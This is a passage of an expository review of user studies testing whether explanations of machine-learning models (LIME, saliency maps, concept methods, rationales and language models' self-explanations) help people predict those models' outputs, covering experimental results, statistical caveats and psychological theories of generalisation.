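Participants shouldn't see an explanation of the prediction they have to make, because it can give away the answer. LIME, a popular method that gives each word a weight, also displays the model's predicted probability for a label, so a participant could read off the prediction. This problem, called *leakage*, can occur even when the explanation contains no numbers. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, imagine a bird detector whose explanation always highlights the upper half of the photo when it detects a bird and the lower half when it doesn't. Anyone who noticed this could predict every output correctly without learning what the detector treats as a bird. Rationales leak too, since a participant who sees that the selector kept only "terrible" can guess the label.

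In a train-then-test design, explanations accompany only the training examples, so they help only if participants learn something that applies to new inputs. This is harder than everyday use, where people would normally see an explanation of the case in front of them. The design also strains participants' memory. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the examples during the test, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had noticed.

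### Five kinds of explanation for film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which made 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One of the two neural networks labelled film reviews positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

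- *LIME* makes many altered versions of an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Participants saw the five words or facts it selected, with their weights.
- *Anchor* finds words or facts whose presence almost guarantees the prediction.
- *Decision boundary* shows, step by step, a small set of changes that would flip the label.
- *Prototype* shows a known case that the model treats as similar to the input.
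- *Composite* combines the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output on an altered version of an input, first without an explanation of its output on the original input and then with one. They could see the explanation while predicting in this test because it explained an output they already knew, and half of the alterations changed that output.

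The table gives the change in accuracy after participants saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns divide the same answers by type of data instead of type of test.

| | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 69.7% | 63.1% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
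| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero: LIME for incomes (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, and neither p-value is below 0.01, the threshold under a standard correction for testing five methods. But the intervals are so wide that most of the methods could have a useful effect that the experiment missed.

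Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that Hase and Bansal's participants answered the same questions twice, always first without explanations and then with them. No group repeated the test without explanations, so even the small average gains may partly come from studying the examples a second time.

If LIME's gain for incomes is real, it is probably because every record contains the same kinds of facts. A participant who sees that education gets a large weight in several records can apply this to the next one. A new film review, however, consists mostly of words that had no weight in any of the 16 examples.

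In one item from the counterfactual test, the model labeled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment". The altered version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so LIME's weights suggested that the label would stay positive, as it did. With LIME or Prototype, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

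The other review was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model also classified as positive. It classified the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor had attributed the original label to the word "bittersweet", an explanation that doesn't apply to a sentence without that word. LIME gave only tiny weights to the words it selected, so its explanation gave no sign that the changes would matter. After people saw explanations, only seven of their 13 answers were right.

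Participants' opinions of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction, and Composite was among the best rated. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### Editing hotel reviews to change the label

Predicting a label requires weighing everything in the text, but someone who can't do that may still know a few words that push the model one way or the other. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore gave participants a second task. After guessing whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, participants had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident of its label.

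People can detect fake reviews only about 60% of the time, so they have few firm beliefs about the task that could interfere. The two classifiers were right almost 90% of the time. One was a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. The other was based on BERT, a 2018 model that processes words in context.

The 173 participants, about 25 per group, worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Arora and colleagues inserted a test review after every two training reviews so that participants had less to remember. In every group, participants saw the classifier's confidence change as they edited the reviews, during both training and testing. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't change the guest's experience, for example by adding that the staff was unfriendly. The groups with explanations also saw highlighted words, but only during training.

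None of the explanations helped people predict labels. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 61% across the groups, and the largest gain was 3.4 points (95% interval −2.0 to 8.8). These figures include guesses from early in the session, when participants had learned little, so they may understate what people knew by the end. But participants also had far more contact with the model than in most experiments. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

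The groups did differ on the editing task. For the linear model, participants who had seen the true weights reduced its confidence by 8.9 points per test review, compared with 5.9 points for the group without explanations. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level, but the interval they report, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero. The advantage was almost 14 points during training, when the weights were visible.

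The group without explanations reduced BERT's confidence by 9.2 points per test review. LIME made no clear difference (−2.9 points, interval −8.6 to 2.8), and neither did integrated gradients, which estimates each word's contribution from the model's gradients (+1.0, interval −4.6 to 6.6). Participants paid attention to LIME's highlights, but the highlights didn't lead them to effective edits. When they replaced a word during training, their first choice was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time, more often than with any other explanation.

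Arora and colleagues then trained a linear model to imitate BERT, using BERT's labels for about 13,700 additional reviews. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's weights, and another also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most for each label. The highlights alone added 5.0 points (interval −0.7 to 10.7). The highlights and list together added 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9), and participants who saw both flipped BERT's label on 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for participants without explanations.

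### Why a summary can help where single cases don't

LIME and integrated gradients give *local* explanations, each of which covers a single prediction. The word list is a *global* explanation because it describes the model's behaviour across many inputs.

A local explanation may not apply to the next text, because BERT can treat the same word differently in different sentences. The weight that LIME finds for "family" in one review may be wrong for another. The linear imitation uses one weight per word for all reviews. This simplifies what BERT does, but the imitation agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the additional reviews, so participants can usually rely on the weights they learn.

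But consistent weights aren't enough, because the group that saw them only as highlights gained much less than the group that also had the list. Twenty reviews contain a small part of the vocabulary, and the words that matter in them may not occur in the next ten. The list contains the most influential words from thousands of reviews, so participants who had it didn't need to generalise from 20 cases themselves. About one in five edits in the test used words from the list, although participants had seen it only during training.

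Yet the group with the list predicted BERT's labels no better than the group without explanations (55.7% against 57.1%). Inserting a few words that push in the right direction can be enough to change an output, but to predict it, a person has to combine all the words in the review, including the many that aren't on the list. People find this hard even with few features. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants could predict a linear model's estimates of property values when it had two features but not when it had eight.

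Rationales are local explanations, so the participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had to find any general pattern themselves from ten cases. A global explanation would be a list of the words the selector keeps most often across thousands of reviews. If the results for hotel reviews also apply here, such a list might help people write a sentence that changes the rationale, but wouldn't necessarily help them choose between two rationales for a given sentence.

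### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Explanations have helped people predict image classifiers' decisions, but the benefit depended heavily on what the classifier based its decisions on. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person was in one group of about 30 and completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five photos with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new photos without explanations. They could look back at the photos they had studied while making their predictions.

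The experiment had three scenarios:

- *Huskies and wolves.* The classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It was wrong on half of the photos that participants saw.
- *Leaves.* The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape.
- *Foxes.* A standard network distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, and again it was wrong on half of the photos.

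Six groups in each scenario saw different kinds of saliency map. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the photo and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group was needed because people might do better only because they pay more attention when they have something extra to look at.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) later used the same scenarios to test a different kind of explanation. Its method cuts photos into pieces and groups the pieces that produce similar patterns inside the network. Each group is a "concept", such as the blade of a chainsaw. Participants saw example pieces for each important concept, and some also saw heatmaps showing where the concepts appeared in each photo.

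The table shows the average accuracy over the three sessions.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Simple saliency maps | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| GradCAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
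| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Colin and colleagues report significance tests for these averages, but no intervals. For huskies and wolves, GradCAM, SmoothGrad and a third method, Occlusion, were significantly better than no explanation. Simple saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better for leaves. No method helped for foxes. The unrelated maps never brought a gain of more than two points.

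The background cue is easy to learn because it can be stated in one sentence. A participant may expect the classifier to use the animal, but after a few heatmaps that highlight snow, the real rule is fairly obvious. The rule is the same in every photo, so local explanations work well. GradCAM, which has no global summary, came within about two points of the accuracy of CRAFT's concepts alone. Adding heatmaps to the concepts raised accuracy by almost ten points, so the two kinds of information complement each other.

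With the foxes, a map shows which parts of the image the classifier relies on, but not which features of those parts. If the map highlights the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their width, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps were less useful when the similarity was greater. A standard measure of faithfulness, which removes the most highlighted pixels and records how far the classifier's score drops, did not explain the failure.

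But CRAFT, which aims to show what the classifier detects, didn't help with the foxes either. Participants using it were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Naming the relevant parts may not be enough when the classifier's errors depend on fine differences between them.

Explanations can also help when there is no background cue, as with the leaves, but the gains there were smaller and are harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues did not balance the leaves between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. If it was usually right, the highlighted veins and edges may have helped people only by teaching them to tell the plants apart.

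### The same method in another laboratory

The classifiers in these experiments use old designs, from 2014 for the husky classifier and 2015 for the fox classifier. Among newer work, *ConSim* keeps the training and test phases but uses a language model as the participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests both people and language models, but with explanations written by the model whose behavior they predict.

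In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain an image classifier's prediction by finding the few internal features that are sufficient to reproduce it. Their method then blurs parts of the photo until a feature switches off, and draws boxes around the parts responsible. They tested 465 people in five groups per scenario, using otters and beavers because the leaf photos were no longer available. One group saw no explanations and another saw saliency maps as a control.

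For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 85.3%. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 27 points for this gain, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.030). For otters and beavers, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 98.1%, but the two groups had only 18 and 22 people, and the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.156). For foxes, people with VisionLogic scored 83.8%, slightly lower than people without explanations, who scored 85.7%.

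These studies usually report a ratio called Utility:

accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

The ratio can be misleading when the starting points differ. GradCAM for leaves and VisionLogic for otters both have a Utility of 1.10, but GradCAM closed about 30% of the gap to perfect prediction and VisionLogic closed about 83%, because people could already predict the otter classifier well without explanations. The fox results are even harder to compare because, without explanations, people predicted the classifier 60% of the time in the earlier study and 86% in this one. The photos or the classifier must have been much easier to predict in this study.

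The results for CRAFT differ even more. On huskies and wolves, participants with CRAFT scored 94.5% in its developers' experiment but 60.5% in the one by Geng and colleagues, which was worse than participants without explanations. One possible reason is that Geng and colleagues showed every method's explanations as boxes on the photos to make the comparison fair. This may have removed what made CRAFT useful, such as its collections of example pieces. In both studies, participants scored highest on huskies and wolves with the researchers' own method. Better evidence of whether an explanation method helps people would therefore come from a test by someone who didn't develop it, in the format that users would see.

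### Maps that contained the answer

Im and colleagues tested saliency maps with people who had some machine learning experience, using two decisions that developers face. In the first task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photo correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from wrongly labelled photos and mostly detected cars. In the second task, participants predicted whether a network would change its answer after a large rectangle in the photo was blurred. Each task had 32 training examples, followed by 12 questions about individual photos. The first task also had three questions about which network a company should deploy at a station.

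Im and colleagues also included an "oracle", an artificial map they drew to be as helpful as possible. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' maps always revealed the right choice. Some participants saw maps only during training, while others also saw them during the test.

| | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.8% ± 9.7 | 56.9% ± 11.5 |
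| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 65.3% ± 12.3 |
| GradCAM, training only | 68.6% ± 8.9 | 63.1% ± 10.4 |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% ± 9.3 | 54.2% ± 11.6 |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% ± 10.4 | 63.3% ± 11.2 |
| GradCAM, training and test | 66.7% ± 9.8 | 58.3% ± 11.5 |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% ± 8.9 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

After correction, no group differed significantly from the group without explanations. This is only weak evidence that the maps don't help, because the 43 people were split into seven groups of about six. In the first task, a gain had to reach roughly 18 points to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed the 12-point gain that SmoothGrad seemed to produce during training.

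The oracle result is more informative because people who had the answer in front of them during the test still chose the wrong network about a quarter of the time. Leakage therefore inflates scores only to the extent that people work out the code, and here many apparently didn't. Researchers can't count on people missing the code, though, since one as simple as the bird detector's would be easy to spot.

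Explanations may even have distracted people from a pattern in the plain examples. When the network had found no bus or train in the original photo, blurring didn't change its answer. Among participants without explanations, 83% mentioned this pattern when they described the network, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps. One person with GradCAM maps wrote that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The group without explanations had only six people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the maps gave people many more details that could lead them to a wrong rule.

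## How people generalise from examples to new cases

Participants in these experiments had expectations about the models before they saw any examples. One person in the baseball experiment assumed that the classifier looked for bats and gloves. Psychologists have studied where such expectations come from and how people generalise from cases they have seen to new ones. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) combines both lines of work in a formula for predicting what a person will conclude from a saliency map.

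### Expecting the model to agree with you

Yang and colleagues propose that people who know nothing about a model expect it to decide as they would themselves. They showed 41 people 89 photos, each with two labels, one of them correct, and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. When given no explanation, people guessed that it had chosen the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only 30 of the photos. For the photos it got wrong, they predicted its choice 33% of the time.

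However, these people may simply have believed that image classifiers are usually accurate. If the correct label is obvious, we can't distinguish that belief from an expectation that the classifier will agree with them.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) avoids the problem by using choices that have no correct answer. In one of them, 300 people decided how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the bet. They then predicted the average bet of the language model GPT-4o, which was instructed to choose on a user's behalf. On average, people bet 32 tokens and expected the model to bet 36, but it bet 12. In all nine problems that people both answered and predicted, their average prediction was much closer to their own average choice than to the model's.

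People who bet more tokens themselves also predicted higher bets from GPT-4o, by about 3.7 tokens for every ten extra they bet. Those who shared more tokens with a stranger also expected more generosity from the model in a sharing problem they had never answered themselves, so they weren't just repeating a remembered number. Experience with AI tools made little difference. The participants saw none of the model's choices, so these results show what people expect before seeing examples, but not how fast they would learn from them.

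### Shepard's law

An example changes people's expectations about a new case more when the two are similar. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, represented items such as colours and shapes as points in a "psychological space", where similar items lie close together. He found that the probability of extending a response from one item to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, steeply at first and then more slowly.

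Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested this with photos of animals, fruits and vegetables. They told people that one animal had a made-up enzyme and asked how likely another animal was to have it too. For animals, the best-fitting curve was

g(d) = 0.844 · e^(−1.525d) + 0.154

where d is the distance between two photos. The curve gives 1.00 at distance 0, 0.55 at 0.5 and 0.34 at 1. It accounts for 52% of the variation in the animal scores but only 20% for vegetables, and a straight line does almost as well (50% and 18%).

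The decline in generalisation as new cases become less similar to the example is better established than the exact shape of the curve. Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, object to an exponential curve because experimental data often follow a Gaussian curve, which is flat near its peak. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, regards the exponential as typical and the Gaussian as a common exception.

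### From a saliency map to a prediction

In the theory by Yang and colleagues, people compare the saliency map they see with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each label. The more it resembles their own map for a label, the more they believe that the model chose that label. The formula is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photo, c is a label and e is the saliency map. P(c | x) is the probability that a person gives to label c before seeing the map, and P(c | e, x) is the probability afterwards. The sum runs over all the possible labels c′. The remaining term, p(e | c, x), measures how well the map fits the label, and its form comes from Shepard's law:

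p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − sim(e, h)))

where h is the person's own map for label c, and λ is a positive number that determines how quickly the fit declines as the maps become less similar. The similarity, sim, is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that highlight entirely different places:

sim(e, h) = Σ eᵢhᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² · √Σ hᵢ²)

where i runs over the pixels.

Consider a photo of a husky in the snow, with only three regions instead of thousands of pixels. The numbers are invented.

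| | Head | Body | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of what the classifier used | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Person's own map for "husky" | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Person's own map for "wolf" | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier's map has a similarity of 0.36 to the person's map for "husky" and 0.64 to the one for "wolf". With λ = 5, the map is e^(5 × 0.28) ≈ 4 times as good a fit for "wolf" as for "husky". If the person gave "wolf" a probability of 20% beforehand, it would rise to about 50%, or to about 80% with λ = 10. A map equally similar to both would leave it at 20%, however accurately it showed what the classifier had used.

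### How well the theory fits

Yang and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Another 46 people predicted the classifier's labels for the same 89 photos with saliency maps. To estimate what maps people would draw themselves, the researchers had 137 others outline the regions that mattered for one of the two labels, and averaged the outlines. λ was the only parameter they had to fit to the predictions.

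The maps raised people's accuracy from 33% to 47% on the photos the classifier got wrong, and lowered it from 86% to 83% on the others. Overall, by my calculation, accuracy rose from about 51% to 59%. The formula gave 45% and 84%, close to the observed 47% and 83%. It also covered the maps that made people's predictions worse, which happened on 33 of the 89 photos.

Across photos, the formula's accuracy and the participants' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86. This figure wasn't part of the registered plan, and it overstates the support for the theory. The formula starts from the answers of people who saw no maps, so it would correlate with the new answers even if the maps had no effect.

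The comparisons with three rival models are more informative. For each photo, Yang and colleagues fitted λ to the other 88 photos and measured the squared error of the prediction.

| Rival model | Extra error compared with the full theory (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ignores the saliency map | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) |
| Compares maps by adding up the differences between pixels | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) |
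| Replaces the exponential with a curve that doesn't steadily decline | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

The maps clearly changed people's answers in the direction the theory predicts. How the theory measures similarity matters less, since the model that adds up pixel differences achieves almost two thirds of the improvement. The result for the third rival weakly supports Shepard's law, because that rival's curve is symmetrical and gives a map identical to the person's own no more weight than one with nothing in common. Almost any declining curve should do better, and Yang and colleagues did not test a Gaussian.

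The researchers also tested the theory only for the average person. Different people drew the maps and made the predictions, and the researchers excluded those whose drawings differed most from the rest, including 95 of the 160 who drew maps for the correct label. We don't know whether someone with unusual ideas about a photo compares the saliency map with those ideas.

### Belief bias

People can also keep their expectations after seeing many examples that contradict them. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable, not by its logic. "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is a valid argument, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats.

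González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, looked for something similar in predictions of a question-answering system. Participants read a question and a Wikipedia passage and marked the words they thought the system would give as its answer. They then saw its real answer. Each of the 123 participants did this about 35 times, with one of two systems:

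- The *accurate system* had learnt to answer the questions and was right about 75% of the time.
- The *last-word system* had learnt to find the last word of the question in the passage and mark the first place it occurs. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded".

Some passages contained an extra sentence that misleads such systems but not people. Two groups also saw the ten words that mattered most to the system, according to either plain gradients or integrated gradients. The table shows how often people predicted the system's answer after their first 15 questions and, in brackets, how often they marked the correct answer.

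| | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-word system | 16% (48%) | 69% (6%) | 58% (22%) |
| Last-word system, misleading sentence | 12% (34%) | 72% (15%) | 63% (18%) |
| Accurate system | 45% (46%) | 79% (81%) | 84% (88%) |
| Accurate system, misleading sentence | 38% (48%) | 49% (60%) | 52% (35%) |

Without highlights, people never worked out the last-word rule, even though it can be stated in one sentence and they saw the system's answer every time. They marked the correct answer three times as often as the system's. Highlights helped significantly in every case except for plain gradients with the accurate system and misleading sentences. They helped most with the last-word system, where people's own answers were of little use.

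But these highlights were for the same question that people were answering, so they could leak the answer. They also seem to have helped people find the correct answer, since people who saw them marked it far more often with the accurate system on ordinary passages. Part of the gain in that case may come from people reading the passage better.

Integrated gradients looked better for the accurate system, but plain gradients looked better for the last-word system. Testing only the accurate system would not have revealed this difference.

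González and colleagues suggest other reasons people without highlights failed, including a lack of incentive to look for patterns. Still, there is other evidence that expectations about AI can persist. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a language model's right and wrong answers to other questions, and found these generalisations consistent enough for a program to predict.

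### Learning a rule or remembering similar cases

People can retain what they learn from examples as rules, typical cases or sets of remembered examples, among other forms (*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, 2024). For example, someone who concludes that a selector keeps adjectives can apply that rule to any sentence. If they remember only individual selections, they can use them for similar sentences, but by Shepard's law those memories should count for much less in unfamiliar ones.

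Similarity matters even when people make up the categories themselves. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez had people name unfamiliar objects and found that the probability of giving two objects the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity. Reliance on similar cases would also explain why people predicted units in vision networks well when the test photos closely resembled the examples and much worse when they didn't. But inferring too narrow a rule could produce the same drop.

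More examples should help in either case. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, predict that as people learn which items share a property and which don't, their generalisations will come to match the real pattern. Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended Shepard's theory to several examples, using what *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) calls the size principle. If two rules both fit the examples, each new example that fits both makes the narrower rule more probable relative to the broader one. Suppose one rule covers half as many words as the other, and the examples are a random sample of the words that the selector keeps. Ten words that fit both rules then favour the narrower one by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to one.

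Ten examples can therefore be plenty to learn a simple rule without exceptions. Nobody has found such a rule for the selectors that Zheng and colleagues trained. For example, a reader who suspects that the relaxation model keeps every adjective will soon find exceptions and will not be able to predict the next one.

### What a reader expects when one word changes

Yang and colleagues' theory may explain the low score in the matching study. A reader who sees "a strong performance" changed to "a solid performance" notices no change in meaning. They would give the same reason for the label in both cases, so they expect the model to select the same words.

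The formula then predicts a score at chance level. Suppose the reader's own rationale is the adjective and "performance". The longer selection in the question about Zhao has five words, including both of these, so its similarity to the reader's rationale is 2/√(5 × 2) ≈ 0.63. The shorter has three words, including only the adjective, so its similarity is 1/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.41. If the options were swaps, as seems likely, each contains one selection with each similarity, so the reader has no reason to prefer either option.

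The matching study did not test this interpretation. Zheng and colleagues did not ask participants which words they would have selected or whether they expected a change. Yang and colleagues tested only photos and left text to future research.

A simpler explanation is that ten examples contain too little information about the selector and often fail to expose a wrong rule, so even someone with no expectations would have to guess. The score of 45 out of 80 fits both explanations equally well, but I find the simpler one more convincing because it needs fewer assumptions. I wouldn't rely on it entirely, though, because with the last-word system people missed a very simple rule after far more than ten examples.

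### An experiment to separate the two explanations

To separate the effect of people's expectations from the effect of the examples, an experiment would have to remove the expectations without changing the information in the examples. González and colleagues recommend using fictitious subject matter in evaluations of this kind. One group could see English reviews in which a near-synonym replaces one word, while another group sees the same reviews with every word replaced by an invented word of the same length. The selector would keep words of six letters or more, so both versions would be equally informative, but nobody could have expectations about which invented words matter.

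Participants would see either 10 or 100 examples and then say, for each new pair of sentences, whether the selection changed. The selection would change in half of the pairs, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

| | If expectations are the obstacle | If too little information is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| English, 10 examples | Near chance, mostly wrong "no change" answers | Near chance, errors in both directions |
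| Invented words, 10 examples | Well above chance | Near chance |
| English, 100 examples | Slow improvement, still too many "no change" answers | Well above chance |

Before they see any examples, the participants who read English should also mark the words they would select themselves. If expectations are the obstacle, each person's wrong answers should match the words that person marked.

Participants have no expectations about invented words, but the words are harder to remember, which could hide the benefit. All participants should therefore be able to look back at the examples. Ten examples may be enough for both groups to learn a rule about word length, so the researchers should also repeat the test with harder rules.

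## Predicting a language model's answers from its own explanations

In the experiments so far, people had to work out a rule from examples, because neither a rationale nor a saliency map contains one. A language model can explain an answer with a rule, such as "all birds can fly", which a reader can apply to a new question without first studying ten cases. But the model may not follow its own rule, so researchers test whether these explanations help a reader predict its other answers. Most of these tests use a second language model as the reader. In a 2026 study with people, the explanations raised prediction accuracy by only two percentage points.

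### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues define *counterfactual simulatability* as how well an explanation lets people infer the model's outputs on altered versions of the input it explains. For each altered input x′, a person either infers an output h(x′) or decides that the explanation doesn't settle the matter. If C* is the set of altered inputs for which they do infer an output, then

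precision = share of C* for which h(x′) is the model's real output

generality = 1 − average similarity between two inputs in C*

An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question could have perfect precision, but its generality would be low. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions.

People often disagree about what an explanation implies. In one case, a model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some readers thought they could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it would compare the lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, since the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told their annotators to judge only whether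 the explanation logically implies an answer, and to fill any gaps with common sense.

"Do Models Explain Themselves?" (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks: answering yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and choosing between two replies to a post. Predictions based on a model's explanations matched its answers to related questions about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations written before the answer (*chain of thought*) did not lead to substantially better predictions than those written afterwards (*post-hoc*).

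The 80% is hard to interpret because both models are long out of date and because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. But one of their checks shows that the content of the explanations matters. When they made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision on the yes-or-no questions fell from 83% to 38%. A score that far below 50% means the predictions followed the false explanations.

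Mayne and colleagues also object to some of the altered questions. In one example, the model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is honest, nobody can predict the answer without knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

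### A study with 28 volunteers

Hong and Roth supplied the missing baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used StrategyQA, a collection of 2,780 yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" For the study with people, they chose 50 items with GPT-4's answers and explanations, and paired each with seven altered questions. Three of these came from language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3) with no set method for the alteration. The other four followed a recipe:

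- *Presupposition flip* adds a condition that should reverse the answer. One original question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the altered version supposes that someone has first given them the size, shape and weight of real pins.
- *Lexical substitution* replaces the key term with a synonym or a broader term.
- *Scalar adjustment* makes a word like "all" weaker or stronger, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
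- *Contextualisation* adds one or two relevant facts to the question.

The 28 participants were student volunteers. Most used language models often, but only two knew the research on explanations in depth. In the first phase, they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. They had to choose yes or no even when they had no idea, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

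| Altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% |
| Contextualisation | 76% | 82% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Participants did slightly better than a trivial baseline even before they saw any explanation. The baseline, which always predicts that the model will give the same answer as before, would be right about 54% of the time on average across the full set of altered questions, and between 47% and 65% depending on the type of question. The figure could be somewhat different for the 50 items in the user study. The low score on presupposition flips suggests that participants had a definite but wrong idea of how GPT-4 handles an added condition.

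People gave about 14 more correct answers out of 700 with the explanations. Hong and Roth give no confidence interval for this gain. If all the answers were independent, a gain of 14 would be statistically significant only if people had changed about 50 answers or fewer between the phases, and the paper doesn't report how many they changed. So the explanations may not have helped.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, about two thirds of the remaining distance to the top of the scale, while accuracy rose only a twentieth of the remaining distance to 100%. With the explanations, people felt fairly sure of their predictions but were wrong more than a third of the time.

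### Two flaws in the procedure

Even the small gain is hard to interpret because everyone answered the questions first without explanations and then again with them. Some of the improvement could come from thinking about a question a second time, which is the objection Colin and colleagues raised to the earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The order could also hide a benefit if people were reluctant to change answers they had already justified in writing. A control group that answered twice without explanations would show the effect of repetition, including whether confidence rises merely because a question is familiar.

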